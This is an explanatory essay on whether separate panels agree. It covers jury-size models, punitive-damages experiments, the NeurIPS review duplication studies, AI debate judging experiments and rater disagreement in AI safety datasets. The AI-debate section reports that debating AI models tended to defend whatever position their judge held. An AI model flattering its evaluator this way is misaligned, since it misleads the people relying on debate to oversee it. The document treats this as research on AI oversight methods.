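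In *Ballew*, Justice Blackmun argued that fewer hung juries would hurt defendants in particular. The final votes of Kalven and Zeisel's hung juries support him, since 63% had a majority for conviction and 24% had a majority for acquittal. Kalven and Zeisel thought this split made hung juries roughly neutral, because juries that reached a verdict also convicted about twice as often as they acquitted. Both views can be right. A minority on either side may be equally able to block a verdict, but more juries lean towards conviction, so most blocked verdicts are convictions.

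### Choosing a size by weighing two kinds of error

A jury can convict an innocent person or fail to convict a guilty one. If a smaller jury makes the first error more common and the second less common, there may be a size that gives the best balance.

Friedman's 1972 model represents a defendant's apparent guilt as the chance, X, that any one juror will vote to convict. If jurors vote independently and must be unanimous, a jury of n convicts with probability Xⁿ. When X is 90%, six jurors convict 53% of the time and twelve convict 28%. When X is 50%, the figures are 1.6% and 0.02%. The gap between the two jury sizes is widest, at 25 percentage points, when X is about 89%.

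Blackmun cited Friedman for the claim that shrinking the jury convicts more innocent people without much reducing wrongful acquittals. The formula alone cannot establish this, because most of the additional convictions are of people who look guilty, and the claim depends on an estimate of how many of them are innocent.

In 1975, Nagel and Neef started from Kalven and Zeisel's finding that juries of twelve convicted in 64% of trials. They assumed that 95% of defendants are guilty, and that a jury of twelve convicts 70% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones. These assumptions imply a conviction rate of 68.5%, which Nagel and Neef considered close enough to 64%.

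Next they worked out how individual jurors would have to vote. Twelve independent jurors convict 40% of innocent defendants if each votes to convict with a probability of 0.926, because 0.926¹² is about 0.40. For guilty defendants the probability is 0.971, which gives a conviction rate of about 70%. Raising each probability to the power of the jury size gives the conviction rate for other juries. With six jurors, it is 63% for innocent defendants and 84% for guilty ones.

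Finally, to compare the errors, Nagel and Neef multiplied wrongful convictions by ten and added the number of guilty people the jury failed to convict. The factor of ten comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The table reworks their calculation without rounding the jurors' probabilities.

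| Jury size | Innocent people convicted, of 50 | Guilty people not convicted, of 950 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.0 | 285.0 | 485.0 |
| 8 | 27.1 | 201.0 | 472.5 |
| 7 | 29.3 | 178.4 | 471.4 |
| 6 | 31.6 | 155.2 | 471.4 |
| 5 | 34.1 | 131.2 | 472.5 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 81.0 | 478.7 |
| 1 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 491.1 |

The total is lowest at six or seven jurors. Nagel and Neef put the optimum between six and eight and chose seven.

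They knew that independent voting was unrealistic. If every juror had a 93% chance of voting to convict even an innocent person, twelve jurors would almost never acquit unanimously, but about 30% of real juries did. So they averaged this model with one in which all jurors respond to the evidence in the same way and size therefore has no effect. To match the 67.7% of individual votes for conviction that Kalven and Zeisel recorded, the independent model could have only about 11% of the weight. The best size was still seven, but size now made almost no difference, with a total of 483.1 for seven jurors and 485.0 for twelve.

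### How easily the optimum moves

The best jury size depends on the ten-to-one weight. The same formula gives a best size of one juror at five to one, four at nine to one, and 12 at 13 to one. Benjamin Franklin thought it better that a hundred guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and at that weight the formula gives about 56 jurors.

American courts disagree on the ratio. Parisi and Singh (2025), in *Juries in flux*, list ratios that state courts have endorsed, from one to one to a hundred to one. Courts in Florida and Rhode Island both use Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, but Florida tries most felonies before six jurors and Rhode Island uses twelve. Judges may quote such ratios without meaning them as precise instructions, so a mismatch between ratio and jury size is not necessarily a mistake, but it does mean that we cannot determine the correct weight from existing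 law.

The share of defendants who are guilty matters as much. Nagel and Neef set it at 95% because proof beyond a reasonable doubt might mean about 95% certainty, but that is how sure a jury should be before it convicts, not the share of defendants who are guilty. They found that the best jury size rises to 23 if 90% are guilty and falls to one if 98% are. They acknowledged that the assumed share made the model unstable and described their figures as illustrative.

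The 40% and 70% conviction rates are also assumptions, and odd ones, since they make a jury of twelve more likely to convict an innocent defendant than to let a guilty one go. The model counts every hung jury in a guilty person's trial as a failure to convict, although prosecutors can retry the case.

If jurors vote independently and must be unanimous, a smaller jury convicts more of both the innocent and the guilty, whatever the particular numbers.

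Blackmun used the optimum as evidence against juries of five. He correctly reported that the total error rises when the jury shrinks to five or below. But five jurors still do better than twelve in the table, and in the averaged version so does every size from two to eleven. If the model is a reason to reject Georgia's juries of five, it is a stronger reason to reject the traditional jury of twelve. In 1980 the political scientist Bernard Grofman argued that Blackmun had misread the text he based his opinion on.

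Blackmun also left out that the optimum of seven applies only when the jury must be unanimous. When Nagel and Neef allowed dissent, a jury of twelve that could convict by eleven votes to one had the lowest weighted total of errors. In the version with independent voting, that jury convicts 39 of the 50 innocent defendants, nearly twice as many as a unanimous twelve. Its total is still lowest because it convicts so many more of the guilty, who outnumber the innocent nineteen to one.

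### Models that reach other answers

Later models mostly differ in how they treat deliberation. In 1979, Alvin Klevorick and Michael Rothschild studied how jury size and voting rules affect both verdicts and the time juries take. Helland and Raviv's 2008 model treats deliberation as a random walk, in which the number of votes for conviction drifts up and down until everyone agrees. The model implies that jury size does not affect the chance of convicting an innocent defendant or acquitting a guilty one.

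In the simplest random-walk model of deliberation, each change of mind is equally likely to go either way. A side's chance of winning then equals its share of the first vote, so a jury that starts 8–4 for conviction convicts two thirds of the time. Averaged over randomly drawn juries, the chance of conviction equals the share of the public who would convict. If that share is 60%, juries of six and twelve both convict 60% of the time, and two juries of either size reach the same verdict 52% of the time. The larger jury represents the public better at the start, but the randomness of deliberation cancels that advantage.

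Mock juries with a two-thirds majority for conviction convicted 67% of the time, as a random walk predicts, but those with a two-thirds majority for acquittal acquitted far more often than it predicts. Strong initial majorities also prevailed in about 90% of the real trials that Hans and colleagues studied, so deliberation there preserved at least some of the advantage of a larger jury.

Parisi and Singh's model requires unanimity and assumes that each juror reads the same evidence with some random error, then votes to convict if it seems to meet the standard of proof. In the model, larger juries reach fewer verdicts and fewer correct ones overall, because they lose more convictions of guilty people than they add protection for innocent people. The best jury size depends on the standard of proof and on how often prosecutors retry a case after a hung jury. If they never do, a hung jury has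 the same effect as an acquittal. One of the two researchers had been a consulting expert for Florida's Attorney General in an earlier case about jury size, though they state that the views are their own.

In a 2020 simulation, Watanabe weighed accuracy against deliberation time and found that a jury of about twelve did best. The simulation assumed majority voting with a tie-breaking rule, so its juries could never hang. Parisi and Singh criticise it for this, because most American criminal juries have had to be unanimous.

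## Do separate panels agree on moral and value questions?

Courts almost never deliberately put the same case to two juries, but it can happen by accident. According to Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a book of jury experiments, a single judge in Alabama presided over two identical cases against the car maker BMW, each with its own jury. One jury set punitive damages at $4 million, while the other gave nothing.

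Setting punitive damages is as much a moral judgement as a legal one. The jury decides how badly the defendant behaved and what punishment that deserves, and nobody can look up the right amount. Researchers cannot tell from a single pair of verdicts how often juries differ, so they have had to produce repeated verdicts on the same case themselves.

### Artificial juries

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein investigated why punitive awards vary so much. They also explained their results to lawyers in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short descriptions of a customer suing a company over an injury. They produced 28 versions by varying the size of the company and, in some cases, the severity of the injury. They asked everyone to assume that the customer had already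 received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6. A third group named a punitive award in dollars.

These people never met. The researchers had a computer draw twelve answers at random for each of the 28 versions and treated the middle value as a jury's verdict. They then drew new juries for all 28 and measured how closely the two sets of verdicts matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets ranked and spaced the versions the same way, and 0 would mean that one set was no help in predicting the other. The table gives the typical correlation over many such pairs.

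| What jurors were asked for | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 |

Changing the scale improved consistency more than adding jurors did. Twelve people giving punishment ratings were more consistent than thirty people naming sums. Because chance variation shrinks with panel size in a known way, the table can be used to estimate the consistency of other panel sizes. Two individuals' punishment ratings would correlate at about .4 or .5, so one person giving ratings would be roughly as consistent as twelve people naming sums. A jury naming sums would need about 60 members to match twelve people giving ratings. These figures are rough because the verdicts were medians, not averages.

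If two juries whose ratings correlate at .89 each sorted the cases into a more serious half and a less serious half, they would put about 85% of the cases in the same half, assuming the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The correlation is not itself a percentage of agreement.

### Why dollars are harder than ratings

Sunstein and colleagues attributed the erratic awards to scaling without a modulus, the psychological term for a reference point that gives everyone's numbers the same meaning. People who judge the loudness of sounds with no upper limit and no reference sound, for example, each invent their own unit. The 0-to-6 scales had an upper limit and labels at both ends. A dollar scale has a meaningful zero but doesn't indicate which sum counts as severe. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a group that rates a defendant's misconduct at four and might award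 $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

For the version that people most wanted to punish, the middle 95% of simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. Punishment ratings even predicted the public's preferred award, measured as the median across everyone who named a sum, better than juries' own dollar awards did (correlations of .77 and .69). The researchers therefore suggested, as one option, that juries could give a rating, which a formula based on surveys of the whole population would convert into money. The formula would have to allow for the size of the company, since people tended to set larger awards against larger firms.

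Some of the inconsistency comes from a few enormous awards. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that real punitive awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the differences between large sums. Sunstein and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that defendants pay in dollars, and the dollar amounts can still vary widely.

The high correlations for ratings are also partly due to the choice of cases. Twelve of the 28 versions had average punishment ratings between 4.7 and 5.2, and six had ratings of about 1.2 or below. Juries' ratings could correlate highly if they separated the terrible cases from the trivial ones, even if juries often disagreed about which of two terrible cases was worse.

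These cases also did not raise contested value questions. Men and women, richer and poorer people, and Black, white and Hispanic respondents ranked them almost identically, with correlations above .96 between the groups' average ratings. Women gave slightly higher ratings, by about a third of a point for punishment. The researchers warned that such agreement might not extend to cases about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. A better scale removes disagreement about what the numbers mean, but there is no reason to expect it to produce agreement among people who differ on whether the conduct was wrong.

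Exxon, which had an interest in evidence that punitive awards are arbitrary, paid for the study, although the researchers wrote that the company bore no responsibility for their conclusions. Its funding is a reason for caution about the proposed reforms, but the difference between .42 and .89 is large and matches what psychologists had already found with unbounded scales in the laboratory.

### What conferring did to the awards

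The simulation assumed that a jury's verdict would be close to its median member's answer. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested this assumption with about 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each person privately recorded a dollar amount or a punishment rating from 0 to 8, and groups of six then had to agree on a verdict.

When the verdict was a sum of money, discussion made awards even less predictable. It also raised them, and 27% of verdicts equalled or exceeded the highest sum any member had privately chosen. One jury awarded $15 million after three members had favoured $10 million and the other three $2 million, $300,000 and $200,000.

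The spread may be wider partly because the awards were larger. In a case about a defective yacht, the median was $450,000 for individuals and $1 million for juries. If discussion had multiplied every jury's award by the same factor, the dollar gap between any two juries would have more than doubled, while the ratio between their awards stayed the same. But a verdict that follows the most severe member will also vary more than one that follows the middle member, because it depends on whether the jury happens to include one of the few people who would award a huge sum.

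If the median member's rating was four or more, the jury usually ended up with a higher rating, and if it was below four, the jury ended up with a lower one. Discussion therefore pushed the ratings of serious and trivial cases further apart, which would make the cases easier to distinguish.

Discussion could move two juries that hear the same case further apart. If the public would rate a case at about four, one jury might start at 3.5 and another at 4.5 just because of who was drawn. Discussion would then move the first down and the second up. In a clear case, nearly every jury would start on the same side and move in the same direction. Discussion would therefore reduce agreement most in close cases, where agreement is already lowest. This is an inference from the average shifts, and testing it would require many juries for each close case.

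### Giving the same jury a similar case twice

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, studied whether the same jury reaches the same verdict when it meets again to consider a similar case. Jurors who remember their first discussion may simply repeat its result, so the researchers had them talk by text under pseudonyms and changed the names each juror saw at the second meeting. The jurors did not realise that they had deliberated together before.

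According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials, and juries matched their earlier decision about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined the answers of people who had not talked to each other, those decisions matched only about 46% of the time. The researchers wrote that "mere voting" had "led to randomness." The article's writer took the results to mean that people are more consistent in groups than alone, but Hu and colleagues describe juries and individuals as equally consistent.

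This need not conflict with the statistics of separate votes, in which adding members makes a panel more reliable. The researchers compared the same people's decisions on two similar cases, which is not repeat agreement. If a jury is almost evenly divided, one changed mind can reverse a majority vote, so the same people can easily contradict themselves.

Hu and colleagues found that deliberation made juries consistent partly by strengthening the majority's initial view. That might make a jury more likely to repeat its own decisions without making it agree more with other juries. Suppose one jury starts with a small majority for punishing a user and another with a small majority against. After discussion, each holds its view more firmly and is likely to repeat it in the next case, but the two juries disagree as much as before, or more. A figure of 63% for the same jury is therefore weak evidence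 of how often a different jury would reach the same decision.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared individual court judges' decisions on pairs of similar cases and found that judges were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Most judges decided 60% to 80% of pairs the same way when both cases were their own. When the cases came from two different judges, the decisions matched only about 50% of the time, and no more than about 60% for any two judges. Some mismatches may have been justified, since the cases were similar but not identical. But that applies to both comparisons, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

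### Two committees for the same paper

The largest test of separate panels on identical material comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. Reviewers assess each paper for qualities such as rigour, novelty and importance. Their assessments cannot be checked against a correct answer, and two competent reviewers can disagree because one cares more about novelty and the other about rigour.

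In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Each committee assigned a paper at least three reviewers, who could discuss it, and an area chair. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the committees that anyone else was assessing the same paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

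| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The committees agreed on about three papers in four. Because most papers are rejected, two committees that each accepted a quarter of them at random would still agree on more than 60%. The real committees got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

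The 2021 figure also makes the committees look slightly more consistent than they were. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, almost exactly the 2014 rate.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark decisions that might have gone the other way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those cases as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Some disagreement on close cases is expected, but on 24 papers the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. If a panel's members have talked to each other, their unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

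The two sets of committees agreed less on the highest honours. They chose 29 and 25 papers for a talk or other special prominence, and only three papers were on both lists. When two co-authors of several papers ranked them by merit, they also disagreed about the order of roughly a third of the pairs. Co-authors presumably knew the papers better than any reviewer, so more information would not necessarily have removed the disagreement.

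### How much three reviewers are worth

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. After they adjusted for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half of the remaining variance was shared by all of a paper's reviewers (1.28 on their scale) and about half was specific to individual reviewers (1.27).

From these numbers they predicted a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or .50, between the two committees' scores, and regarded it as consistent with the .55 they observed. But .50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. Each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, which should have cut the individual part, 1.27, to a third. The expected correlation is then 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or .75, well above the observed .55.

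The three reviewers therefore provided less information than three independent reviewers would have. A panel's effective size is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as its actual votes. For a correlation of .55, the effective size is about 1.2 reviewers per committee, and even at the top of the margin of error it is only about two.

A likely reason is that reviewers of the same paper shared influences other than its quality. If discussion brought their scores together, Cortes and Lawrence's model would have counted the shared opinion as part of the paper's merit, and a second committee would not have shared it. But the 2021 results suggest that discussion was not the main cause, because the correlation between committees was almost the same before discussion (.575) as after it (.586).

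Cortes and Lawrence's simulation has the same problem. With three independent reviewers, it predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers chosen by the first. The actual figure in 2014 was about 50%, a gap they thought could be due to chance because so few papers were involved. The 2021 experiment had more than four times as many accepted papers and again gave about 50%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, unless reviewers became much more subjective between the two experiments.

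### Ethical concerns about the papers

The NeurIPS reviewers also made a judgement closer to a moral one when they decided whether to flag a paper for ethics review, for example because of its possible effects on society. In 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 of the papers in the experiment and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, both committees flagged 3 (7%). Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not random, but a paper flagged by one committee would usually not have been flagged by the other. The committees made the same choice about 96% of the 882 papers, but nearly all of that agreement comes from papers that neither flagged.

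Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. If so, the problem resembles the one with dollar awards, in that reviewers may have agreed on which papers were troubling but differed on how troubling a paper had to be to be flagged. The data cannot distinguish this from real disagreement about ethics. One way to find out would be to ask every reviewer to rate papers on a scale with described points.

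### Citizens' panels on the same question

Citizens' juries and assemblies come closer to questions on which people's values conflict. Their organisers choose members of the public, brief them, and ask them to recommend a policy. Some organisers run several panels on one question. In German planning cells, groups of randomly selected residents follow the same programme in parallel, and British organisers have put the same questions about health data to pairs of juries.

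Panels on moral and value questions are harder to compare than juries or conference committees, because they often write recommendations instead of choosing between two options. Two reports might share their main recommendation but attach different conditions to it. The organisers should decide what counts as agreement before they see the reports, since almost any two reports on the same subject have something in common.

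Votes are easier to compare, but votes in small panels vary a lot by chance. If the public is evenly divided, the shares voting for a proposal in two panels of 20 will typically differ by about 16 percentage points, even if members vote independently. One panel could back the proposal by 12 votes to 8 and the other reject it by 11 to 9 even if nothing went differently in their discussions. A few matching pairs would not prove much either. If the true rate of repeat agreement were only 57%, as in the example of five people and a 60–40 public, three pairs would all agree about one time in five.

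Agreement might also come from something the panels share besides the public's views, such as a slanted briefing from the same experts. Changing the experts would test for this, but it would also add variation unrelated to who was drawn. Separating the two effects would require many panels. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, considers it impossible to run realistic experiments that capture the full complexity of what theorists mean by deliberation. Comparing panels on a single vote is much less ambitious, and the conference organisers did it with hundreds of papers.

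### Should panels always agree?

Some scholars doubt that agreement between panels is always desirable. The legal scholar Heather Gerken distinguishes between making each jury a cross-section of the community and letting the makeup of juries vary. A minority is outnumbered on every jury that mirrors the community, but if juries vary, it will sometimes be numerous enough to get the verdict it prefers, much as it can elect its own candidate in some voting districts.

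This argument has some force for contested value questions. If the public splits 60–40, panels of five side with the minority nearly a third of the time, which is not far from the minority's share of the population. Panels of 101 almost never side with the minority.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that if all committees judged papers by the length of their reference lists, they would always reject the same kind of paper, while variation between committees at least gives such papers a chance. Their own committees were not clearly good judges either. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, review scores did not correlate significantly with citations seven years later, although rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations.

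Abramson, replying to Gerken in the *William and Mary Law Review*, argues that the comparison with elections fails because a jury must do impartial justice as well as represent the community. A voter who loses in one district may be on the winning side in another, but a defendant has only one trial and gains nothing from knowing that a different jury acquitted someone else on the same evidence. The objection is weaker when a panel sets a general policy, because no single person's liberty is at stake. But then a verdict that depends on who was selected for the panel binds everybody, including the majority that would have decided otherwise.

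## How much do human judges of AI debates disagree?

Cortes and Lawrence could measure disagreement at NeurIPS because two committees assessed the same papers. Researchers who study AI debate have seldom shown the same debate to several people and compared their votes. They have mainly wanted to know whether debate leads people to the truth, so they have used questions with known answers and counted how many judges answered correctly. Their results still contain some evidence about disagreement.

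### Experiments on questions with known answers

The first encouraging results came from debates between people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it. One judge, who had not read the story and saw only their arguments and some short quotations, decided each debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions of "consultancy", in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

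Some judges did much better than others. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates between people that they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the bottom half judged as many debates as the top half, they averaged at most 78%. Part of this spread must be luck, since the 19 judges would have averaged only about eight of these debates each.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with AI debaters. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, and between four and eight of them answered each of 47 questions in each format. Individual judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. When the researchers pooled the judgements on each question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose to 95–98%. Six independent judges who were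 each right 88% of the time would reach 98.6% by simple majority, with a coin toss to break ties. The pooled judges came close to that, which suggests that they mostly made mistakes on different questions.

Khan and colleagues left open whether pooling cancelled out the judges' errors or the debaters'. The difference matters when a whole panel reads the same debate, because the other members may notice a point that one judge misses, but the whole panel lacks a point that the debater fails to make. Khan and colleagues found that in debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations 67% of the time and the judge had been inattentive 25% of the time. The balance was more even in Michael and colleagues' study, where the honest debater had neglected important evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts and the judge had missed a clear argument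 in 38%. A larger panel would correct many of the judges' errors but few of the debaters'.

Both experiments also excluded much of the disagreement that a random panel would bring. Khan and colleagues selected their judges partly by how often they agreed with one another. Both experiments used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and Khan and colleagues also required those readers to have found the answer unambiguous. These requirements exclude contested value questions by definition.

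### Judges who start from different beliefs

For a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose judges who disagreed at the start. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges completed 448 debate sessions on 121 factual claims. Each judge decided alone and could question the debaters, so two judges of the same claim read slightly different debates. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. The mainstream judges finished at 71.1% and the sceptical ones at 69.0%.

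The two groups were equally accurate but could still have disagreed by getting different claims wrong. The closest thing to a measure of agreement is a comparison between people and an AI model, GPT-4o. It judged the same sessions and reached the same verdict as the human judge 68% of the time. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher figure suggests that some claims or debates misled both people and the model.

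About 24% of mainstream judges' verdicts and 28% of sceptical judges' verdicts after a debate differed from their answers before it. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, changed more answers (38% and 35%) without improving overall accuracy. A single persuasive adviser can therefore make verdicts less stable than two opposing advisers do, at least on questions like these.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments give the clearest evidence of how much the choice of judges matters. They describe earlier debate experiments as relying on one judge each, although Khan and colleagues had already pooled votes after the fact. Carro and colleagues also pooled votes afterwards. They analysed the answers of 507 people, who each took part in one session, and later sorted 216 of them into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same narrow question. In the conditions these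 groups came from, 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three judges voted independently at that rate, the majority would be right 62.8% of the time, and the groups' majorities were right 62.5% of the time. With only 72 groups the match is partly luck, but voting seems to have helped about as much as expected from independent votes.

Before the debate, the researchers asked everyone a broader question about the topic, such as whether anyone had built a working quantum computer, and recorded who held the mistaken view. After the debate, 30 of the 36 groups in which most members had started with the correct view reached the right verdict, compared with 15 of the 36 in which most had started with the mistaken view. If the two kinds of group made mistakes independently, a group of one kind would agree with a group of the other only 44% of the time, slightly less than the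 50% expected if both guessed at random. If half the population held the mistaken view, half of all randomly drawn groups of three would have a mistaken majority.

Debate helped the mistaken groups, which had been right only 19% of the time beforehand. But the judges' earlier beliefs still strongly affected the verdict, even though the questions had right answers and few people have strong feelings about the topics. People's values are probably at least as hard to shift, although these experiments did not test that.

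Discussion did little to reduce disagreement among the judges. In the groups that conferred, 4.7% of judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 5.5% switched from right to wrong. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. This is a problem for any scheme that weights votes by confidence, because discussion may make panel members surer without making them more accurate.

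| Experiment | Human judges | Judges for each question | Accuracy of one judge after a debate | Accuracy of pooled votes | Evidence on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | One per debate | 84% | None | Top half of judges right at least 90% of the time |
| Khan and colleagues | 21, chosen from 30 | 4 to 8 in each format | 88% | 95% to 98% | Used agreement to select judges |
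| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 | One per session | 70.1% | None | 68% agreement between people and an AI judge |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | One per session, grouped in threes afterwards | 57.6% | 62.5% | 83% or 42% right, depending on the group's earlier beliefs |

Pooling several judgements from AI models brought much smaller gains. Khan and colleagues found that a majority vote over three GPT-4 verdicts raised accuracy by four points, and that adding more votes raised it no further. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement from increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven. Copies of one model probably share most of their errors, so seven copies may have an effective panel size not much above one. A developer who used copies to save money on recruiting people would lose most of the benefit of a larger panel.

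### What remains unmeasured about values

Judges in these experiments had to find an answer that somebody had already marked as correct. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges were in effect working out what the question's author had in mind. When a real user asks an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on that person's situation, including "their values and goals". They also warn that debate might work differently on political and ethical issues.

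The measured differences between judges are therefore mostly differences in error. The experiments cannot show how people who followed the arguments perfectly would split on a question of values, or whether hearing both sides would bring their votes closer together.

Carro, Mester and colleagues staged debates on subjective questions in 2025, but the judges were AI models playing assigned characters. The researchers first asked each debating model which position it favoured, then gave it a judge whose views conflicted with that position. The models usually chose to defend the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had first favoured. Yet when the researchers compared the arguments in pairs, those against the model's own view received higher ratings for quality.

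If people respond the same way, the population verdict on a value question will depend partly on which model does the debating, because a model that leans towards A would make a better case for A before every panel. The models also readily adopt the judge's view, which is another reason to use a panel with mixed opinions, since no single position would please everyone on it.

In debates between people, researchers have used small panels to decide which side argued better. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), some participants defended a position they opposed, and at least three peers judged each debate or essay. The judges tried to identify insincere participants and chose the most persuasive argument, and their majority vote decided who earned a bonus. The researchers knew who was sincere, but persuasiveness is a matter of opinion. If 60%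 of participants found one side more persuasive, two randomly chosen panels of three would agree only 54% of the time.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which several randomly drawn panels of people judged the same AI debate on a value question, so it is unknown how often such panels would reach the same verdict.

### Many people rating the same conversation

Researchers have repeated human judgements of AI behaviour, and these are often matters of opinion. Companies and universities pay people to rate whether a chatbot's reply is safe or a comment is offensive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and merge them into one label before releasing the data. The merged label hides how the raters split.

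*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents a collection of safety ratings designed to preserve disagreement among raters, and criticises earlier safety research for neglecting differences between populations. One part of the collection contains 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, and all 123 raters judged every conversation. A second part, according to *SimBench* (2025), contains 990 conversations, with 173 raters from the United States and India and an average of 72 responses per question. Raters answer yes, no or unsure when asked whether the chatbot's last reply seems unsafe for any reason.

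The first part is well suited to measuring reliability without new data. A researcher could repeatedly draw two separate panels of, say, 25 from the 123 raters and count how often their majorities agree on a conversation. The result would describe only those 123 people's immediate reactions, since they don't hear arguments from either side.

Other datasets include more raters but have fewer ratings of each item. One has 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people, with about five ratings each. Another, D3code, has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries. Five ratings are too few to estimate how a population would split on a single comment. If opinion is evenly divided, two groups of five will differ by about 25 percentage points on average in the share who call the comment offensive, compared with about 6 points for two groups of 100.

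### Predicting how a chosen jury would vote

Simulation lets researchers estimate the judgments of many more people than they can afford to recruit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new example. The user sets the makeup of the jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit, predicts their votes and averages them, then repeats this with new draws. It outputs the median of the juries' averages.

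Because the system draws many juries, its result depends little on which jurors are picked in any one draw, unlike the verdict of a court that seats a single jury. The system also predicts each juror's vote, so it can show how divided a jury would be. A model trained only on majority verdicts would lose that information.

Stable output can still be wrong. If the model misjudges how some group of people would vote, the mistake recurs in every simulated jury, however many are drawn. A user who gives half the seats to a group that makes up a tenth of the population will get a consistent verdict, but it may differ from the population's. Applying the method to AI debates on values would also require data on how people vote after hearing such debates, and those data are missing.

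### More items or more raters?

Anyone who pays for human judgements must choose between rating more questions and collecting more ratings per question. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which is better, largely because they wanted to estimate different things.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings that followed the patterns in real datasets. They compared an imaginary AI model that responded just as human raters would with one whose responses were slightly distorted, and checked whether a statistical test could identify the better model. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item when they scored models by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's average rating of an item and people's. For a fixed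 total number of ratings, it could be better to collect as many as 100 per item on fewer items.

The gap between a model's responses and the raters' answers can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out across items. If five people rated an evenly divided yes-or-no question and the model gave five responses, even a perfect model would appear about 25 points off. That would hide a small real difference between two models. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, more items worked better than more raters, because small errors in an average seldom change which model is closer.

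Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict throughout. Pandita and colleagues allowed for this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. Their recommended numbers depend heavily on the material:

| Ratings resampled with raters tracked | Smallest total that gave a significant result | Best number of raters per item |
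|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 to 5,000 | 40 or 100 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 1,000 to 2,500 | Usually 1 to 20 |

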